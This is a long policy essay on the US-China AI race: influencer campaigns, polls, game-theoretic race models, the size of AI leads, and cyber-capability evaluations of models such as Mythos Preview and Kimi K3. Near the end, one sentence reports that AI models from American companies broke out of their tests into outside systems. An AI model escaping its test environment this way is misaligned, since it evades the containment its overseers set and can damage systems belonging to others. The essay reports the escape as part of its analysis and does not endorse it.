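The pitch has since moved to social media. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported the launch of Build American AI, a nonprofit that wants federal AI rules instead of state ones. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that the nonprofit was paying lifestyle influencers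 to praise American AI and warn about China's. One of them told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labelled the video an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it.

*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article on the same campaign, says a marketing agency offered $5,000 per video about China and AI and chose influencers with left-of-centre audiences. The sample scripts covered China stealing American jobs, and one ended with the line "I'm Team USA!!!"

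Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a second investigation published in November 2026, found a larger operation. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles on AI. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and others defended Nvidia's sales to China, one with a headline about ensuring "American AI dominance". Only three took a cautious view of AI. The evidence is indirect. The investigation traced shortened links through a web domain that it connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that declined to comment. It doesn't establish who paid for each campaign.

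The two investigations show that someone thinks these messages are worth paying for, but not whether the messages work. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online in Beijing, used Wired's report as evidence that the United States hypes a Chinese AI threat.

### What surveys can show

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether talk of China weakens support for AI regulation. Such an experiment would show a message about China to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone about regulation. The closest published experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

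All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The article urging investment made little difference to either answer. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

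Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only what an extra article added to that framing. The result therefore may not mean that race talk is weaker than warnings about races. The experiment also didn't ask about regulation. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a pilot study of 199 Americans by Zhang and Zu, is less relevant. It found that people were less willing for the government to encourage a technology if a foreign country owned it, which is weak evidence about their views on rules for American companies.

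Ordinary polls do cover regulation, but their results conflict. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, asked people the same question before and after raising the threat of China leading in AI. Support for limiting rapid AI development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing it as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%. The poll had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of mentioning China from the effect of hearing a one-sided prompt and answering again.

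In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even when warned that China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, although their support was weaker than Democrats'. An earlier survey by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so they care about the rivalry but don't rank it above safety. Mentioning China probably weakens support for regulation without removing it, since about half or more of the respondents in both polls still wanted limits after thinking about China.

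Voters didn't cancel the May signing, however, and nobody has run an experiment on how the race argument affects presidents or senators. The evidence on policy consists of speeches, submissions and votes. It shows who used the argument and what happened next, but not what would have happened without it.

### Whether China is racing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat race rhetoric as a danger in its own right. They argued that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage people to cut corners on safety or could raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. They didn't dismiss the race as imaginary, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead.

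Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing towards AGI while China pursues long-term development. Elsewhere he calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his view that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed it.

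Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI+ programme never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing describes AI as a technology to spread through the whole economy, much like electricity or the steam engine. It also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which it would probably have to do for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI.

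The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026), an Austrian report from September, describes leading Chinese developers as determined to do whatever is necessary to overtake the United States. There is plenty of competition to build better models, but little public sign that the Chinese state believes the race has a finish line. The state could have secret plans, although a project on that scale would be hard to hide for long.

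The idea of a finish line also has problems. Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* what exactly the two countries were racing towards, though they agreed that China's military and surveillance uses of AI were a serious worry. Arbel and Tokson add that a leader who speeds up can also speed up its rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first major model to improve its answers by reasoning at length before giving them. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek matched it with R1. The best case for a finish line is recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to slow it down, but this is unproven, and Americans who expect explosive self-improvement have a coherent reason to talk about a race.

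### How talk could start the race

Even if China isn't racing now, talk of a race might make it start. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, a rival sees this as a threat and responds, and the first state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a conflict.

Words alone could lead a country to race by making it doubt that its rival will hold back. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a country believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A speech that lowers a government's estimate of *p* from 70% to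 60% would therefore lead it to race, even though neither country's aims have changed.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gets permanent dominance. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability, so no amount of reassurance helps. Belief in a finish line can therefore make each side more suspicious of the other, and can make racing look worthwhile even to a government that trusts its rival completely.

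*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) gives a real example of such a loop, comparing how officials and internet users in both countries discussed R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia weakened so that it could sell them in China under the export controls. American officials took R1's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed and that China had to innovate on its own. Each government found a reason to do more of what it was already doing. Ordinary users on Reddit, by contrast, talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

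In this example, the controls did at least as much as the rhetoric to make Beijing want its own chips. It would have wanted them after losing access to American ones, whatever speeches accompanied the ban. American race talk also started partly as a response to China's 2017 plan. After nine years of such talk, AI+ is still mainly an economic programme, which counts against the claim that American rhetoric has already pushed the Chinese state into a race for AGI. The risk that it will do so later seems real but unproven.

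*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* (2025), the one experiment from the Chinese side, found that reminding randomly chosen internet users of the technological conflict with the United States made them more willing to share their data. This suggests that reminders of the rivalry can make people accept things they would otherwise resist, at least in an online survey.

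### How Beijing hears calls for a slowdown

Chinese state media treat calls to slow AI down as another form of race talk. After Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, the state-run Global Times ran several articles on the American debate. In one, republished by Sputnik as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), Chinese commentators argued that both sides want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming lead.

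Amodei asked for a slowdown and for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay. *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), from the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, reported his view that America can slow down only to the extent that this gives China no room to catch up. Because he paired the two requests, a Chinese reader can easily take this as a proposal to preserve the present order with the United States on top, though that reading is hostile.

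State media publish what the Party wants people to hear, which may differ from what officials think. An earlier Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also quoted experts who said that a winner couldn't escape the shared risks of AI. Two months later, Xi called for coordination on those risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country survey that public support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States.

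Some Americans are just as suspicious of people who want to slow AI down at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds, said lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Wealthy technology investors have claimed that China pays local activists to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that this theory was spreading despite a lack of evidence.

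In both countries, then, talk of a race lets people dismiss safety advocates as tools of the other side. Samm Sacks saw this effect in Shanghai in July 2025, when the Action Plan came out during an AI conference. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the harm more concretely than most of the theory does.

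## What a lead of a few months is worth

People who talk about winning a race with China rarely say what another month of lead would be worth. Its value depends on how fast AI is improving, what the leader does with the time and how quickly the follower learns from the leader, so it can't be given as a single figure.

### The arithmetic of months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert two hours. If horizons double every *D* months, a lead of *L* months lets the leader's model handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as its rival's model can.

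| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Two American models then beat the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. At the four-month rate, a country with a seven-month lead has models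 that can complete tasks 3.4 times as long as its rival's can, up from twice as long at the older rate.

A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as useful, though. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be checked by a computer, while most jobs are messier. The human experts also had no prior context for each task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but an experienced employee might do it much faster. A 50% chance of success is also too low for a lot of work.

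*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. So an American lead in coding could be large while the lead in research judgement is small, because nobody's models are good at it yet.

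The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are factors of ten. The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The table needs only the doubling time, so its ratios are fairly reliable. It is much less certain how much a given ratio is worth, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure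 of AI has equal steps that represent equal improvements.

Comparing the two sides month for month also assumes smooth progress, but some abilities arrive suddenly. Breaking into AISI's simulated corporate network takes 32 steps, and no model completed all of them until April 2026. Until then, a lead of several months gave no advantage on that test, but that month it gave a large one.

### How leads shrink

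Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is the cheapest way to catch up, but it passes on only the abilities those outputs show. In July Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much better at general work than at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so few answers to them would have been in Moonshot's training data. The explanation is unproven, but if it's right, safeguards against misuse also protect part of the lead.

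Theft has no such limit. A model the size of K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single hard drive. A thief with enough chips could run it at once. The training recipe is smaller and may be worth more, because it also helps with the next model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model. Such a theft could erase the American lead within a week, even if that lead took years to build.

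Much of what a follower needs isn't secret. Labs publish papers, and researchers who change jobs remember what worked and, just as usefully, what didn't. In 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, and put him in charge of its AI research as chief scientist. Export controls on chips don't prevent this kind of publishing or hiring.

Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for a competitor to catch up. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's first release, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. That release was only a preview, and measured from the finished version in December 2024, the lag was closer to six weeks. OpenAI had been working on the approach for much longer than four months, but DeepSeek could skip the stage of wondering whether it was worth trying, which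 is often the longest stage of an expensive research bet.

DeepSeek then published its method, and American labs could read it. Information leaks in both directions, but the leaks help the follower more because the leader already knows most of what it reads.

### How leads could grow

With seven times China's compute, American labs could in principle run seven times as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at seven times the scale. The advantage in discoveries will be smaller, because researchers try their most promising ideas first. Using AI to do the research could produce a larger advantage.

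METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Using the estimate of two times, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7.

If American labs could all do this and Chinese labs couldn't, the lag in months would understate how far ahead the American labs were getting. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and then moves at double speed for a year, while China continues at the old speed. American labs make 24 months of progress, measured at the old speed, and Chinese labs make 12. The gap grows from seven months of progress to 19. But the Chinese labs end the year where the American labs were two and a half months into it, so the measured lag is only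 nine and a half months.

If Chinese labs also speed up, to one and a half times the old pace, through leaks or their own AI tools, the measured lag falls slightly by the end of the year, to six and a half months. Journalists would report that China was catching up, even though the gap in progress had almost doubled, to 13 months at the old pace.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

Whether such a gap keeps growing depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Sceptics such as Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this.

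A simple version of the dispute is about the value of one number, *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research effort so far makes AI 2^*r* times as productive. Each doubling of productivity then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 2.8 months and the third takes 2. If *r* is 0.5, the three doublings take 4, 8 and 16 months.

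If China follows the same path as the United States but stays seven months behind, the gap in AI productivity depends on *r*. When *r* is 2, American AI is about four times as productive as Chinese AI on the day China starts, and 27 times as productive five months later. When *r* is 0.5, the ratio falls from 2.75 to 1.8 over the same five months. The 27 isn't meant literally, since no real process keeps *r* at 2 for long. But a small early lead becomes a large one if *r* is above 1, and shrinks if *r* is below 1, even if the follower steals nothing.

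The doubled pace at Anthropic surprised people who already expected fast progress. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. The doubled pace is evidence against the view that AI can't help much with its own development, but it doesn't settle the value of *r*. Research could double in speed once, as AI takes over the coding, and then stop accelerating because the remaining work needs judgement or more chips. The useless evaluations in METR's tests suggest that judgement is still a bottleneck. The time research takes to go from twice the old pace to four times would be better evidence about *r*.

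### Mythos Preview and the repair of Firefox

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best available test of what a lead of a few months is worth. The model had an unusually clear advantage in one field, and defenders had an obvious job to do before attackers got something similar. Its developer also limited access to a few major technology companies, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

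Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the most useful account of what early access was like. Its engineers started in February with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, which found 22 flaws, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. They then built a system in which many copies of a model search different files, write a test to prove each suspected flaw is real, and pass the results to engineers. When Mythos Preview arrived, they only had to swap it in.

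Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, 180 of them rated high severity (Mozilla 2026). One had been in the code for 20 years. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the model found nearly three-quarters of the 423.

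These numbers overstate the danger that Mozilla removed, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a browser, and Mozilla doesn't check whether each one is exploitable. But they may understate the value of the preparation, since more than 100 people contributed code and the work would have taken much longer if Mozilla had begun in April with nothing built. The model failed repeatedly at one kind of attack because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of the browser, so some of the best defences did not depend on early access.

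Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws. By then the head start was already shrinking, and the first competitor to narrow it was American. Less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

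### Kimi K3 in July

Chinese claims to have caught up began in June. The security company 360 said it had developed a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The evidence for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was stronger because outside tests put it in roughly the same range as Mythos at spotting flaws in targeted tasks (Sivesind, *Alert*, 2026). But Epoch AI warns that finding a flaw is different from being able to exploit it, and GLM-5.2 was well behind at carrying out attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it got about as far on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

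The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their main test of exploitation was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
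|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, a difference that could easily be luck with so few attempts. By July, though, the best American models were completing it six or seven times in ten. The difference on the browser flaws, 0 against 20, is too large to be luck.

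One hundred days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the best Chinese model, K3, could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network but could not write the hardest kind of exploit. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so K3 may have been more useful to a criminal in July than a stronger American model.

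### When China caught up

A Chinese model probably matched Mythos Preview in October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

If so, the model had plenty of hacking skill left. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives some of the scores. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two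 of ten. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

AISI didn't compare K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview itself, so the match is inferred from the newer model. I am less confident of it for browser exploits, where K3 had been weakest, than for attacks on networks. The lead lasted about six and a half months from the April announcement, or seven if it ended when anyone could download a comparable model. Counting from February, when Anthropic's own staff got access, it lasted eight. AISI had cautioned in July that open models might not match the spring's big jump on the usual schedule, but they more or less did.

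Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had done so a week before AISI published its comparison. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027. Each time the frontier advances, defenders therefore get some time to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. Mozilla's system for finding flaws should make that work easier for Firefox next time.

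### What the months were worth to defenders

We can't tell what share of the world's vulnerable software was repaired by October, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to start with. But a rough model shows who benefits from a longer lead. Suppose that once defenders get the new AI, the number of dangerous flaws left in a piece of software halves at regular intervals. The table gives the share still open when attackers catch up, using guesses for how long each halving takes.

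| Time to halve the flaws | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a browser that updates itself) | 1% | Under 0.1% | Almost none |
| 6 months (a well-run company's systems) | 45% | 25% | 6% |
| 24 months (hospital equipment, old factories) | 82% | 71% | 50% |

A seven-month lead is plenty for a browser, and further months add almost nothing. The well-run company gains the most from an extra five months. The hospital remains vulnerable in every column, and would benefit more from faster repairs than from a longer American lead. If it halved its flaws every six months instead of every 24, a seven-month lead would leave it better off than a two-year lead does now.

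The model is optimistic because it assumes every defender has the new AI on the first day. Most organisations weren't in Project Glasswing and had to wait for their suppliers to find the flaws and send out fixes. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. For a time, then, the lead was of little direct use to US allies, although Washington describes it as protecting them.

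### The nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States gained less from this lead than it had hoped, and the Soviet Union rejected its 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States was also slow to build bombs, with about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948.

The secret leaked in ways that look familiar. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and within days the US government published an official account of the general methods. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. In July 1949, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet test was mid-1953. The test came the next month, so Washington had overestimated its remaining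 lead by about four years.

Even with the design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build reactors, and that took most of the four years. Advanced chips are a similar constraint today, which is the best reason to take the comparison seriously.

The comparison with America's atomic monopoly breaks down because the Soviet Union had no bombs at all until August 1949, whereas China already has AI nearly as good as America's and improves it every few months. A four-year lead would also be much larger in AI. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, the leader's AI would be 12 doublings ahead and could complete tasks about 4,000 times as long. AI might also help the leader build better AI and so extend its lead, whereas an atomic bomb couldn't help design the next one.

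A few months' lead in AI is also easier to use than the US nuclear monopoly was. President Truman could use the monopoly only by threatening to destroy cities, which he was reluctant to do over anything short of a major war. A government with a lead in AI can use it every day to repair its own networks or quietly break into someone else's.

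## A narrow US lead compared with the position today

By most estimates, the United States led China in AI by four to nine months between July and November 2026. People who argue for a narrow lead of several months are therefore mostly arguing to keep the present position, along with its dangers. From here, China could catch up, the lead could stay the same size while AI becomes much more powerful, or the lead could widen to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends.

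AI will presumably grow more powerful whether or not the lead changes. The middle column of the table shows the effects of more powerful AI if the lead stays the same. The columns on either side show only the effects of changing the lead, and the effects of more powerful AI would be added to these.

| Harm | China draws level | Lead stays at 4 to 9 months while AI grows stronger | Lead widens to 12 to 24 months |
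|---|---|---|---|
| Repression inside China | Little changed: present models can already do most of the monitoring | Worse: AI agents could replace more of the human enforcers | Better for a year or so, if chip controls delay the newest tools |
| Rules abroad | Worse: Chinese models would win more users | Little changed: cheap open models already spread without being the best | Better: fewer countries would settle for Chinese models |
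| Unsafe racing | Worse: American labs would have another close rival | Worse: the same haste, with more dangerous systems | Little changed: American labs would still race one another |
| Preventive conflict | Better: China would have less reason to fear being overpowered | Worse: a lead of a few months could start to look decisive | Worse: China might conclude that it can't catch up |
| Cyber attack | Worse: defenders would lose their head start | Worse: organisations that repair slowly would face stronger attacks | Better: well-run organisations could fix more flaws in time |
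| Abuse of power in the leading country | Little changed: a rival's AI is some check, but fear of it can excuse emergency powers | Worse: AI could replace people who might refuse orders | Worse: no foreign AI could help to expose or resist it |

Five of the six harms get worse in the middle column, even though the US lead stays the same. Keeping the lead at its present size would therefore not prevent the danger from growing.

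### The disputed entries

Anthropic would probably object to describing unsafe racing as "little changed" under a longer lead, because it expects less pressure to cut corners when Chinese labs are further behind. A longer lead would give American labs more time. If they all agreed to work at half speed while Chinese labs kept their current pace, a seven-month lead would run out after 14 months and an 18-month lead after three years.

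But a lead gives the United States more time for safety work only if somebody decides to use it that way. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both said in September 2026 that they were slowing some of their companies' work, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Politicians were less willing. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that with heavy regulation "we'll lose the race to China," as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. President Trump said of AI that "we can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Johnson feared losing the lead and Trump was confident in it, but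 both opposed slowing down. If a government won't use a seven-month lead for safety in either case, it's hard to see why it would use an 18-month lead that way. A later government might decide differently. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

Parity removes one motive for war, the fear that waiting means permanent defeat. Equal rivals can still stumble into a war over Taiwan or misread each other in a crisis. Parity could therefore reduce the risk of preventive conflict even if the overall risk of war rises, as it does in RAND's *Cold War 2* scenario, in which China draws level.

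Whether a longer lead would improve the rules abroad depends partly on how Chinese labs release their models. In May, Anthropic thought these labs were starting to keep their best models to themselves. But Moonshot has since released K3 as an open-weight model and promised to do the same with K3.1 Pro. As long as a government can download a strong Chinese model for free, it may prefer an 18-month-old model it controls to a newer one that an American company can switch off. So "better" in that row probably means a modest improvement.

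A US lead in AI is a good defence against cyber attack for an organisation that gets the new models early and repairs its systems quickly. It does much less for slow repairers such as hospitals, which will face stronger attacks even if the gap between the two countries stays the same. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a simpler account than the one in the table when he said in November that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

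The hardest entry to judge is abuse of power under a longer lead. A decent argument for "better" is that leaders who want emergency powers usually point to a threat, and a rival two years behind is a poor excuse for putting the best AI into a single secret project. In *AI 2027*, fear of a rival only two months behind leads OpenBrain to take over other companies' computing power. On the other hand, ambitious leaders can find other excuses, such as terrorism or a domestic emergency, and having no comparable AI outside their control would let them get away with significantly more. This second argument seems slightly stronger.

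### Whether a lead brings bargaining power

Anthropic writes that productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. In its good scenario, the lead gives the United States leverage over China on AI governance, on trade and in the wider rivalry, but Anthropic doesn't explain how that leverage would work.

James Fearon and other political scientists explain wars with a bargaining model that fits this case quite well. Suppose the winner of an unrestrained race gets benefits worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. The leader wins with probability *p*, but racing also brings a probability *r* of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Instead of racing, they could agree to go slowly and divide the benefits. Each side will accept any share that is at least as good as what it expects from racing:

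- the leader needs *p* × (1 − *r*)
- the follower needs (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

These add up to 1 − *r*, so an amount *r* is left over for the two sides to divide. If *p* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.2, the leader needs 0.48 and the follower 0.32. If a bigger lead raises *p* to 0.9, the leader needs 0.72 and the follower only 0.08. The leader can then get much better terms, which is what Anthropic means by leverage. But the amount left over is still 0.2, because it depends on the danger that both sides see in racing, not on the length of the lead.

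Disagreement about the facts can also make a deal impossible. Suppose the leader puts its chances, *p*, at 0.9 and sees no danger, so it wants a share of 0.9. The follower puts the leader's chances at 0.6 and the danger at 0.2, so it wants 0.32. No division satisfies both. Real estimates may differ about as much, given that Trump says the United States is ahead by a lot while China's state media put the gap at 3%.

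Nuclear history gives Anthropic's view some support, but more of it is evidence against that view. The Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after Soviet forces had roughly caught up. For years China refused to join nuclear arms talks, saying its arsenal was much smaller than those of the other two countries. But strength does sometimes help. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came after the United States had put new ones in Europe.

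The obvious thing for Washington to offer Beijing is chips, but selling them would shrink the lead that gave Washington its leverage. If Washington refuses ever to sell them, China would get no chips in return for cooperating. This leverage is useful only to a government prepared to trade away part of its lead, and Anthropic's proposals focus entirely on protecting that lead.

### The talks of 2026

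While the American lead was narrow in 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Expectations for AI at the Washington summit were low. On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," and that China took the same position, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. In his opening remarks that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

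At the summit, the two countries nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms. The one visible difference is that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI", although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that an American account of what China agreed to needs checking against the Chinese one.

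A channel for incidents could be valuable. That summer, AI models from American companies had broken out of their tests and into outside systems. If one of them got into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone could call to explain. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating, although the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

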